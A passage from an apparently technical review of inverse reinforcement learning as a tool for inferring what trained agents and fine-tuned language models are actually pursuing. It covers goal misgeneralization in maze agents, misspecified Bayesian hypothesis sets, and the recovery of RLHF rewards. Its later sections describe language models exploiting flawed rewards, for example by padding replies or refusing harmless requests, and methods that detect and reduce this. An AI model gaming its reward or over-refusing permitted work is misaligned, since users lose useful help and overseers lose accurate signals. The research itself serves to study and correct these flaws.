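But counts of which object an agent reaches first need a baseline, because the agent may step on one object on its way to another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. When they placed a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze, an agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, on its way to the line. The researchers therefore treated a rate of 80% as a full preference.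 IRL can make this correction without a separate baseline, because it takes into account where the agent was heading and gives little weight to an object that was on its route anyway.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found a problem with the original test that neither method would correct automatically. The game shrinks its image before passing it to the network, which made line objects invisible about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. The agent may have gone to the yellow gem in some mazes because it could not see the red line. An IRL algorithm that used the true positions of the objects would wrongly infer that the agent disliked the line.

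When both objects were visible, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a green line instead, many agents preferred the line. Screens represent yellow as a combination of red and green, and the researchers concluded that each agent had learned to find the goal mainly through one of these two channels. On a black background, agents were about evenly split between a red line and a green one. How strongly an agent preferred the green line to the red one explained 56% of the variation in agents' choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

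The agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and training levels. A diagnosis of one trained network may therefore not apply to another trained in the same way. In a further set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Whether colour or shape has more influence also depends on the set-up, since shape usually influenced Brown and Young's maze agents more than colour did.

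Counting only final outcomes can also discard evidence about an agent's goal. In Armstrong and colleagues' test, the standard agent reached the coin in 3.63 percentage points more levels than the program that always went right. Over 50,000 levels, this difference is too large to be chance, but the agent could have either wanted the coin a little or been better at staying alive. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent. The agent trained on the chosen reward went back for the coin from the same position, so the coin was reachable. Each jump at the wall is evidence against the coin as the standard agent's goal, but the whole episode counts as a single miss.

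Inference is also more useful when an agent values several things. In Monster Gridworld, the number of shields an agent collects depends on how much it values them and how close they are. An IRL model could separate these effects by estimating the value of a shield relative to an apple once the monsters are gone. That estimate could then help the investigator predict the agent's choices in a grid with fewer shields, where the original count would help little.

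The same applies to one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied it in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). In training, the cheese had always been in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. Mini and colleagues tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese split from the route to the top right corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

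Whether the agent reached the cheese depended on the maze, although this count alone suggests an agent that mostly seeks cheese, with lapses. A statistical model predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The model's three inputs were the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the distance from the point where the routes split to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. A test set with the cheese farther away would probably have given a much lower count for the same agent.

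The distances are correlated with each other, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, examined this problem in a follow-up analysis of four maze properties and found strong evidence that two influence the agent and weak evidence that a third does. The fourth was a statistical artefact. Choosing mazes where the distances vary independently would help, just as moving the coin separates it from the end of the level.

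Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network, which gives evidence that does not depend on a rationality model. They found 11 channels, each a grid of activations, that track the position of the cheese. They replaced these activations with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. In many mazes, raising a single activation was enough to send the agent towards a place with no cheese. The position of the cheese therefore affects the agent's choices, even though the agent often goes elsewhere.

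The straight-line distance to the cheese predicted the agent's choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. When the walk was equally long, the agent was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line. An investigator could not reproduce this behaviour by weighting a reward for the cheese and another for the corner, both discounted by the number of steps needed to reach them. The discounted reward for the cheese would depend only on the length of the walk. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an online essay about the same agent, reports that the researchers had expected just these two goals and at first dismissed mazes that did not fit as exceptions.

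## When the agent's real goal is not among the hypotheses

Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the listed goals, even when the agent pursues none of them. If Mini and colleagues had computed a posterior over only two goals, the cheese and the corner, they would not have learned from it that straight-line distance also mattered.

### A corridor with swapped exits

Suppose an agent in the seven-cell corridor starts in cell 4 and always walks left. In layout 1, exit A is in cell 1 and exit B is in cell 7. In layout 2, the exits swap places. The investigator considers only two goals, exit A and exit B, with equal priors. They assume a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 and a discount of 0.9, and record two steps in each layout.

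As before, two steps left have a probability of 0.697 if the agent's goal is at the left end and 0.035 if it is at the right end. The likelihood for both layouts together is the product of the likelihoods for each:

| Goal | Likelihood, layout 1 | Likelihood, layout 2 | Likelihood, both | Posterior, exits only | Posterior, left end added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit A | 0.697 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
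| Exit B | 0.035 | 0.697 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Left end | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.486 | – | 0.91 |

Layout 1 alone gives exit A a probability of 0.95, and layout 2 alone gives exit B the same probability. Pooling the layouts gives each exit a probability of 0.5. This even split comes from strong evidence against both goals, although it could be mistaken for a lack of evidence. If the investigator adds "reach the left end" as a third goal with an equal prior, that goal's posterior is 0.486 / (0.486 + 0.025 + 0.025) = 0.91.

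### False confidence from more data

The split is even only because the investigator used the two layouts equally often. Each run in layout 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by 19.7, and each run in layout 2 divides them by 19.7. After 12 runs in layout 1 and 8 in layout 2, the odds favour A by about 150,000 to 1. With 8 runs in layout 1 and 12 in layout 2, they would favour B by the same amount, even though the agent does the same thing in every run. If a coin toss decides the layout for each of 100 runs, there is a 92% chance that one of the exits ends up with a probability above 0.99.

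*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives a similar example in which a fair coin is assumed to land heads either 20% or 80% of the time. Both hypotheses are equally wrong, yet the posterior often strongly favours one of them. If the coin instead lands heads 60% of the time, 80% is the closer hypothesis, but after 50 tosses the posterior still has about a 10% chance of favouring 20%. That chance would be about 2 in 100,000 if the coin landed heads 80% of the time.

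With enough data, the posterior usually settles on the hypothesis that predicts behaviour least badly. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states this for a finite list in which every hypothesis has some prior probability and one is closest to the truth. The probability of the closest hypothesis tends to 1, even though it is false. "Closest" means having the smallest KL divergence from the process that produced the data. Each observed move changes the log odds between two goals by

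log π₁(a|s) − log π₂(a|s),

where π₁ and π₂ are the action probabilities under each goal. On average this equals the difference between the two goals' KL divergences from the agent's behaviour, so even a small difference adds up over many moves. When several hypotheses are equally close, the posterior may never settle, as Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed.

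The closest false hypothesis can depend on the mix of conditions in the data. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) proves that when this mix keeps changing, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that are nearly the closest for the mix so far. An investigator who chooses the mazes therefore influences which wrong goal the posterior favors.

Even when the true hypothesis is missing from the list, inference can still rule out some of the others. In a test on models of brain wiring, *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* removed the model that had generated the data from the candidates. The posterior concentrated on one or two of the remaining models instead of spreading evenly, and the models it rejected completely were almost all among those least like the true one. But rejection is less informative when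 the candidates are about equally wrong. After the 12 and 8 runs in the corridor, the posterior rejects exit B, even though exit B is only slightly further from the agent's behaviour than exit A.

Resampling the data can expose this kind of false confidence. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined a comparison of nine models of the economy in which one had a posterior probability of 0.99. They sampled the original data with replacement to create 1,000 new datasets. In 35% of these, one model had a probability above 0.99, but which model it was varied among five of the nine. Resampling the 20 corridor runs in the same way would favour exit B in about 13% of resamples, each time with a probability above 0.99.

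Oelrich and colleagues found that overconfidence is likely when the models approximate the data in very different ways, have a lot of flexibility that they do not share, or underestimate how variable the data are. A short list of distinct goals meets the first condition, and setting β too high meets the last.

Another remedy is to give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power η below 1. With η = 0.1, the probability of exit A after the 20 runs is 0.77 instead of more than 0.9999. In the regression experiments of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, lowering η made predictions much better when the model was wrong and data were limited. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian measure of fit did not work, so the paper uses a different criterion. A lower η makes the investigator less sure of exit A, but it does not add the left end to the hypotheses.

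### Goals that a list can leave out

A reward made of weighted features can only represent preferences over what the features measure. If the features include an object's colour but not its shape, no weighting is correct for an agent that seeks crosses. When most crosses are red, the inferred goal will be red objects. The mistake becomes visible only when the agent passes a red ring to reach a blue cross. A list of objects as candidate goals also leaves out goals defined by position or direction, such as the left end of the corridor or the CoinRun agent's apparent goal of moving right.

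An agent's goal may also vary with context. For example, it might seek exit A when a lamp is on and exit B when the lamp is off. If the investigator's description of the state includes the lamp, one reward function can cover both cases. Otherwise, the data from the two cases support different exits, as in the swapped layouts.

A hypothesis set that includes every possible reward for each state and action can still leave out the agent's real goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. It proves that some Markov reward can express a task in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. It also gives an efficient algorithm that finds one reward for a set of small environments or reports that none exists. An investigator could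 apply this algorithm to an agent's policies in several layouts. If the algorithm found no reward, the agent may be responding to something missing from the state description, or it may be making mistakes.

Markov rewards cannot express some goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a Markov reward can reproduce an agent's ranking of policies over several objectives only if the agent weighs them linearly. It therefore cannot express "go as far as possible, provided that crashes stay below a limit". Markov rewards also cannot express aversion to risk in the total return, such as preferring a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, or goals about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start".

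These limits are hard to detect in a single environment because, as Skalse and Abate also show, any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some Markov reward. Such a reward could fit a risk-averse agent's choices but rank its alternatives wrongly.

The agent may also have no stable goal, either because it follows reflexes, like the devices described by Orseau and colleagues, or because its goal changes between episodes. The posterior then concentrates on whichever listed goal best fits the recorded mix of behaviour.

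### Goals that depend on the past

Suppose one button produces an apple and another a pear, and an agent wants to maximise the smaller of its two totals. Skalse and Abate point out that the best choice may depend on what the agent has already collected. Suppose also that the agent alternates between the buttons and that the state does not include the totals. An investigator then sees each button pressed half the time in the same state. The Boltzmann model fits best when the buttons have equal value, so the investigator infers that the agent is indifferent between them. The model assigns a sequence of 20 presses a probability of about one in a million, although anyone who knew the last press could predict the next.

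Abel and colleagues describe a similar problem in a world with two states and two actions. The task is to choose a different action in each state, which two policies do. A reward that makes both policies optimal makes each action optimal in each state, so choosing the same action in both states is also optimal. In their tests on small random environments, almost every setting had some randomly chosen tasks that no reward could express, so the problem also arises outside contrived examples.

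A *reward machine* adds the missing memory. It consists of a few nodes that represent stages of a task, and labels that mark the relevant parts of the environment. When the agent enters a cell, the cell's label determines which node comes next and how much reward the agent gets. An agent that patrols rooms A, B, C and D in order may need to move differently in the same corridor depending on which room comes next.

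In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer both the nodes and the labels without observing any rewards. Their method compares pairs of histories that end in the same cell. If the agent's action probabilities differ after the two histories, they must have led to different nodes. A logic solver then finds the machines with up to a chosen number of nodes that satisfy these constraints. A separate IRL step assigns the rewards.

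Histories longer than the number of states times the square of the largest allowed number of nodes provably add no further constraints. For a 4×4 grid and four nodes, that limit is 256 states, but histories of nine states were enough in practice to recover the patrol task, apart from the names of the nodes and labels. The method also recovered a task of carrying items between two places while avoiding a danger zone.

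The computing resources needed grow quickly with the length of the histories. At length nine, the patrol task produced about 414 million informative pairs, taking up 24.8 GB, and Shehab and colleagues gave the solver only a sample of them. When they tested histories on which the remaining candidate machines disagreed most evenly, they stored only 292,000 pairs and needed about one hour instead of two. With its larger setting, this method found the correct machine in 96.6% of 30 trials, using histories of up to 13 states.

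The agents in these tests followed exact maximum-entropy policies, and Shehab and colleagues assumed they could read the policy for every history. A trained network with memory would be harder to analyse because its action probabilities may differ slightly after almost any two histories, and an investigator would have to decide which differences matter. Shehab and colleagues also distinguish memory of progress through a task from memory that an agent needs because it cannot see everything. An investigator could confuse the two and treat a network's memory of where it saw a key as an extra stage in its goal. A network that has no memory and sees only the current screen can have a goal with stages only if the screen shows its progress.

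### Testing whether any goal predicts well

Detecting that the real goal is missing requires comparing the listed goals with a baseline outside the list, such as random choice. In the swapped corridor, exit A and exit B each give the four recorded moves a probability of 0.025, while choosing each move by coin toss gives 0.0625. Both goals therefore predict the moves worse than chance, which can't be seen from the even split between them.

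A stronger test uses *held-out* behaviour, which was not used in the inference. Suppose an investigator infers the goal from two steps in layout 1. The posterior then gives two more left steps in layout 1 a probability of 0.67, well above the coin's 0.25, so it passes the test. It would fail in layout 2, where it gives the same steps a probability of only 0.07. Holding out whole layouts is therefore more informative than holding out random episodes.

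In a *posterior predictive check*, the investigator draws goals from the posterior, simulates an agent with each one, and compares a feature of the simulated behaviour with the same feature of the real behaviour. Whether the check reveals a mismatch depends on the feature chosen. For the agent that alternates between apples and pears, the simulations match the share of presses on each button, but over 20 presses they repeat the previous button 9.5 times on average, while the real agent never does. For clinical trials, *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* recommends using such checks together with alternative models and, when a model rests on strong assumptions, independent data.

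*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β to detect goals missing from the hypotheses. The method infers β together with the reward weights, keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. If the most likely β is low for every set of weights, no available reward explains the behaviour well.

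In the swapped corridor, the best-fitting β for either exit is about 0.7, which predicts the better move only about 53% of the time. For the left end, the fit keeps improving as β rises.

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The possible rewards used three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights a high β. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, a distance that was not among the features, every set of weights had a low β.

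The method failed to detect a missing feature when a listed feature happened to match it. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the method confidently inferred a preference about the laptop. It can also raise false alarms. The mathematically best way to keep the cup near the table was to lower it immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the correct feature was on the list, and the result was clear only when all 12 demonstrations were combined.

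An investigator can also add a *catch-all* hypothesis for behaviour that none of the candidate goals explains. Bobu and colleagues did this for people who push a robot to correct its movements. Their model estimates the probability that the known features explain a push. If the features do not explain it, the model treats the push as noise, so the robot changes its goal less. In a study with 12 participants, this method significantly reduced errors when the relevant feature was missing and made no significant difference when it was present.

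Random choice can serve as a catch-all in the corridor. With equal priors on exit A, exit B and random choice, random choice has a posterior of 0.56 after two steps in each layout and over 0.999 after ten runs in each. But if more than about two thirds of the runs use layout 1, exit A predicts better than random choice overall, and with enough runs exit A ends up with the higher posterior. Random choice also doesn't suggest another goal. It is a very poor description of an agent that always walks left, and it gets the highest posterior only when the exits describe the agent even worse. Orseau and colleagues' device hypothesis would be harder for the exits to beat, because it can learn simple rules.

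### Wider spaces and the role of the prior

Instead of adding a catch-all, an investigator can allow more goals, for example by letting the agent have a different goal in each layout. "A in layout 1 and B in layout 2" then fits the observed behavior exactly as well as "reach the left end". But if every combination is equally likely beforehand, the investigator can't predict which exit will be the goal in a third layout.

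Averaging over all the combinations penalises this flexibility. In each layout, "left end" gives two steps left a probability of 0.697, while the wider space gives them 0.366, the average of 0.697 and 0.035. Each layout in which the agent walks left therefore multiplies the odds for "left end" by 1.9, and ten such layouts multiply them by about 620. *Bayesian model selection for multilevel models using integrated likelihoods* counts this penalty as an advantage of Bayesian methods, but warns that priors containing little information are often unsuitable when data are scarce.

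A neural reward network allows a much wider space of rewards. If it takes the whole image as input, it can express positions, shapes and contexts that nobody listed, but it may also learn a separate reward for each level. Methods that fit one best network do not average over the alternatives, so they lose the automatic penalty. The network's predictions in a new level then depend on its design and training, which act as an unstated prior. Bobu and colleagues add that a more expressive space makes missing features harder to detect, because some reward can explain almost any single demonstration. It would take many varied demonstrations to show that no reward explains them all.

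The prior in a wide space must therefore favour goals that apply in the same way across situations, and a model of training like Brown and Young's could help justify such a prior. Data can correct some mistakes in the prior. If "left end" starts out 1,000 times less likely than either exit, its probability is only 1% after one run in each layout, but 99% after four runs in each. However, no amount of data from these two layouts can separate "left end" from "A in layout 1 and B in layout 2", so their relative probability depends only on the prior until the investigator tries a third layout.

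## Language models: reconstructing the reward used in fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a *reward model* to predict which replies people prefer, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to the version it started from. That version is useful for IRL because it shows how the model behaved before the reward affected it.

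### Why the log ratio of two models gives the reward

Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives reply y to prompt x. For each prompt, fine-tuning looks for the policy π that maximises

expected R(x,y) − α × KL divergence of π from π₀,

where R is the training reward and α sets the weight of the penalty. As Schulman and colleagues' proof showed for this kind of penalty, the single best policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by the exponential of the reward:

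π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/α) / Z(x).

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. If training reaches this optimum, the tuned model fits the Boltzmann form by construction, with the starting model's probabilities as the baseline. Rearranging the definition of π\* gives the reward:

R(x,y) = α log(π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + α log Z(x).

Suppose the starting model gives a rude reply to some prompt 80% of the time and a polite one 20% of the time. The polite reply earns 1, the rude one earns 0, and α is 0.5:

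| Reply | Starting model | Reward | Tuned model | α × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.20 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Rude | 0.80 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.41 |

The last column differs by exactly 1 between the two replies, as the reward does. An investigator who looked only at the tuned model would conclude that the polite reply was better by 0.31, because the starting model favored the rude reply, which offsets most of the difference in reward.

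The term α log Z(x) is the same for every reply to a prompt but can differ between prompts. We can therefore use the two models to calculate how much more reward one reply earned than another to the same prompt, but not to compare the rewards of replies to different prompts.

The formula also gives a reward for any two models with the same possible replies, regardless of how the second was produced. If someone fine-tuned a model to copy a cookbook, the log ratio would define a reward for which that model was exactly optimal. As with the formula of Cao and colleagues, a perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the model has a goal. The log ratio also covers only what fine-tuning changed. If the starting model already avoided insults, the inferred reward would not reflect this, even though the tuned model reliably avoids them.

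### What incomplete training does

In practice, training stops before the optimum. The effect depends on how the training algorithm changes the probabilities. In an idealised algorithm, the natural policy gradient, stopping early shrinks every log ratio by the same factor, so the investigator would infer the right reward but on too small a scale.

Ordinary policy-gradient training adjusts common replies faster than rare ones because it samples them more often. Suppose a starting model gives a rude reply 60% of the time, one polite reply 39% of the time and another polite reply 1% of the time. Both polite replies receive a reward of 1, and the rude one receives 0. If each reply has its own adjustable score, one small training step raises the log odds of the common polite reply over the rude one about twice as much as it raises the log odds of the rare polite reply over the rude one. An investigator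 who assumed that training had finished would infer that the rare polite reply's reward was about half that of the common one.

### Learning the reward from samples

An investigator who can read both models' probabilities can compute the log ratio for any reply without IRL. IRL is useful when only sampled text is available, or when the investigator wants a separate reward function to inspect and apply to new text.

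Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, show how to learn the reward from samples alone. Take two replies to the same prompt, a and b, one from each model. The odds that a is the tuned model's reply are

π\*(a)π₀(b) / (π₀(a)π\*(b)) = exp((R(a) − R(b))/α).

Beigi and colleagues mix each reply from the tuned model with four from the starting model, then train a network to pick out the tuned model's reply. Z(x) cancels in this comparison, so the network learns the reward, up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. They call this method *contrastive* IRL.

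Even the true reward will not always identify the tuned model's reply, because both models can write similar text. In the example with the polite and rude replies, it would be right only 72% of the time. Accuracy on such pairs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the highest accuracy possible.

### Recovering a penalty on toxic text

The first experiments used much smaller models. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the training reward. To recover that reward, they used *max-margin* IRL, which looks for a reward that separates preferred behaviour from the alternatives as widely as possible. Their reward model was a single linear layer on top of the starting model's internal representation of a text. The training loss penalised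 the reward model more heavily when a toxic text scored higher than a non-toxic one.

The recovered rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. An appendix gives different figures for the smaller model. Its recovered reward correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic test comments but only 50% of the toxic ones, which is an accuracy of about 75% with equal numbers of each.

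These scores measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the training reward. Both recovered rewards scored slightly higher than the classifier they were supposed to recover, whereas an exact copy would have scored the same. For the successful runs, the researchers selected examples so that every preferred text was non-toxic and every other text was toxic. A linear layer trained on such examples is close to an ordinary toxicity classifier, whichever model produced the text.

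Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. This table shows how often each model produced toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings used to test for toxicity:

| Training | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Original training reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Reward recovered after failed fine-tuning | 16.5% | 23.6% |

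The original fine-tuning changed the larger model very little on this test, yet the reward recovered from it was more accurate than the one recovered from the smaller model. A likely explanation is that the larger model's internal representation makes toxic text easier to recognise, so the accuracy reflects that representation more than the model's behaviour.

The last row covers some runs in which fine-tuning left the toxicity of most replies unchanged. The reward recovered from the smaller model was only 50% accurate in these runs. This could count as a correct result, since there was little new behaviour for a reward to explain. But further training with that reward would have made the smaller model more toxic than it was at the start.

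Many different rewards fitted about equally well. The researchers saved the reward after each of 60 training passes and compared eight versions that classified toxicity well. Some gave high scores to harmless text, while others gave very negative scores to toxic text. The researchers interpret these as different plausible preferences. Part of the variation may not matter, because a reward of 10 for harmless text and 0 for toxic text has the same effect on fine-tuning as 0 and −10.

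### A posterior over rewards for text

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a posterior distribution over rewards instead of a single best reward. They fine-tuned models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, mainly to reduce toxicity. For each prompt, they took one reply of about 20 tokens from the tuned model and one from the starting model, and treated the tuned model's reply as preferred.

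The reward is a weighted sum of features from the language model's internal representation, r = θ · φ(y). The prior on each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero. The likelihood for each pair is

P(tuned reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c θ · [φ(tuned reply) − φ(starting reply)])),

where c is a fixed constant. This is the same formula as in contrastive IRL with one reply from each model. The exact posterior has no simple form, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight.

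For Llama-3.2-1B, the inferred reward gave the tuned model's reply the higher score in 75% of pairs. When used to score single texts, it ranked a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one 83% of the time. This measure, called the *AUC*, was 92% for an 8-billion-parameter model. On a second task, with a reward for helpfulness, the pairwise accuracy was about 73% for both models and the AUC was 70%.

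The reported calibration is harder to assess. For the toxicity pairs, the *Brier score*, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.053. At an accuracy of 75%, a quarter of the predictions are on the wrong side of one half, and each has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the score should be at least 0.062. The reported score and accuracy cannot both be correct if they describe the same probabilities on the same pairs.

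### Does a narrower posterior mean a better answer?

Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured the posterior's width by the log determinant of its covariance, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. They compared the result with a single round of inference:

| Measure | One round | Five rounds |
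|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| AUC on single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Log determinant | −196 | −897 |

The paper concludes that updating in stages makes the reward more identifiable. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data are processed in one batch or five, because the product of the likelihoods is the same, so something else must have caused the difference.

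The comparison cannot show that splitting the data helped, because other differences could explain the result. Each round had 3,000 optimisation steps, so the five-round version had 15,000 in total. It also applied the normal approximation five times instead of once. Bou and colleagues do not state whether the single round used all the data or only a fifth of it, so the amount of data may have differed too.

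The gap of 701 is also smaller than it looks. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If the reward has one weight for each, a typical weight's standard deviation was only about 16% smaller after five rounds.

A shrinking posterior does not show that the inferred reward is right. For this likelihood and approximation, the best-fitting variance of each weight satisfies

1/(new variance) = 1/(old variance) + average curvature,

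where the curvature is that of the negative log-likelihood and is never negative. A fully optimised posterior therefore cannot become wider from one round to the next, even if a coin toss decides which reply in each pair counts as preferred. Bou and colleagues treat widening as a warning of conflicting data, but under this formula it could only mean that the optimisation had not finished.

Conflicting data can even produce a narrower posterior than consistent data. For example, a model might have a single weight with a prior variance of 1, c = 1, and 100 pairs whose features differ by 1. If half the pairs favour each direction, the posterior variance is about 0.04. If all 100 favour the same direction, it is more than 0.2, because many large weights fit unanimous choices almost equally well. Shuffling the labels and checking whether the reported width changes much would be a useful control.

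Retraining gives better evidence that the later rewards improved, because it uses only the posterior's mean, not its width. When fine-tuned on the reward from the first round, the starting model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, its replies were fluent and its toxicity fell about as much as under the training reward. More data or more optimisation steps could explain this improvement just as well as the sequential method.

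The posterior variance of the inferred reward can also flag unfamiliar text, as it had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows mathematically when the reward is linear in the features, because an uncertain weight adds more variance when its feature has an unusual value. The inferred reward can still be wrong on familiar text, even when its variance is low.

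Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant marker words into prompts and used the variance to identify the affected replies. It achieved an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.56 for a plain toxicity classifier. But a toxicity classifier isn't designed to detect irrelevant words. A more demanding comparison would use the distance from the training data alone, which requires no inferred reward and, given the correlation, would probably do almost as well.

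### Rewards with known flaws

Recovering a penalty on toxicity is an easy test, since anyone who reads the replies could guess the penalty. Beigi and colleagues used a wider range of training rewards. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each of five reward models, some for general quality and one for safety, and inferred a reward from about 50,000 prompts. The rank correlation between the inferred and training rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but in the results it is the maximum. Between 89 and 93% of the replies in the top tenth under one reward were also in the top tenth under the other. A model that exploits flaws in its reward would be expected to produce replies that score this highly.

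They then trained new policies on the inferred rewards and compared them with the original tuned model. GPT-4 judged the head-to-head comparisons:

| Policy | KL divergence from tuned model | Average training reward | Win rate against tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Copying the tuned model's replies | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Training on the inferred reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
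| Direct preference optimisation | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Tuned model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Training on the inferred reward recovered most of the training reward but removed only about half of the divergence, which fell from 0.046 in the starting model to 0.024. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, came closer on every measure. Contrastive IRL has the advantage of producing a reward that an investigator can analyse.

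Beigi and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Because the last layer of the reward network is linear, the inferred reward is a sum of contributions from these features. They looked for features that made unusually large contributions for replies known to exploit the training reward.

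The method was tested on three flawed rewards. One diverged from a separate measure of quality, one favoured long replies and one favoured refusing harmless requests. For the reward that favoured length, the method flagged 22 features, associated with long-winded explanations, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The flagged features identified replies that exploited the reward with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for hand-written rules and 0.68 to 0.72 for the flawed reward itself.

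When the researchers penalised the flagged features in further training, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is stronger evidence than the detection scores because it shows that changing the flagged part of the reward changes the behaviour it was meant to explain.

The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of exploitation, so somebody must already know roughly what is wrong. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use on unanticipated flaws. The detection test also doesn't compare the method with a classifier trained directly on those examples, which would be a natural comparison.

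Reward models for general quality probably agree with one another on many replies, so an inferred reward with a correlation of 0.87 to the reward used in training may correlate almost as strongly with the other training rewards. Comparing each inferred reward with all five would show whether the method can identify the one a model was trained on.

### Would a plain toxicity classifier do as well?

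A recovered reward can become a better classifier while moving further from the training reward. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, introduced *failure-aware* IRL, which adds a correction to the reward, trained only on pairs that the reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. In one version, the method finds these pairs from the inferred reward alone. In another, it also uses toxicity labels. The models were again small and fine-tuned to avoid toxic text:

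| Method | AUC | STARC distance from the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, without toxicity labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Failure-aware, with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

Patel and colleagues use a version of the distance in which opposite rewards are 2 apart, and unrelated rewards would be about 1.4 apart if their scores were normally distributed. They write that the method without labels, which was the best classifier, came closest to the training reward, but their results show that ordinary maximum-entropy IRL came closer.

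They also prove that demanding a larger margin on the difficult pairs shrinks the set of rewards that fit, and conclude that the distance to the true reward cannot increase. This does not follow, because the smaller set may exclude the true reward. The method always treats the tuned model's reply as better, but that reply is sometimes the more toxic one. Requiring it to score higher by a wide margin then pushes the inferred reward away from the true one.

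The choice of prompts adds to the problem, because Patel and colleagues kept only those with a toxicity score above 0.5. On such prompts, the models are likely to differ most obviously in toxicity, so almost any method would find that difference. If fine-tuning had also taught a model to flatter its users, these prompts would provide little evidence of it. Patel and colleagues note that the recovered reward may miss the model's broader preferences.

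Successful retraining also does not show that the reward came from the model's behaviour. Models retrained on the failure-aware IRL reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the training reward. But using an independent toxicity classifier as the reward would probably have reduced toxicity too.

As a direct control, researchers could train the same reward layer on toxicity labels, without text from the tuned model, and measure its distance from the training reward. If that distance were no larger than the IRL reward's, IRL would have added nothing. They could also add a preference that nobody would guess to the training reward, such as a small bonus for replies that contain a number. A method that infers the reward from behaviour should find this bonus, which a toxicity classifier could not. Beigi and colleagues' tests on length and refusal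 come closest to this.

### Trade-offs in polite speech

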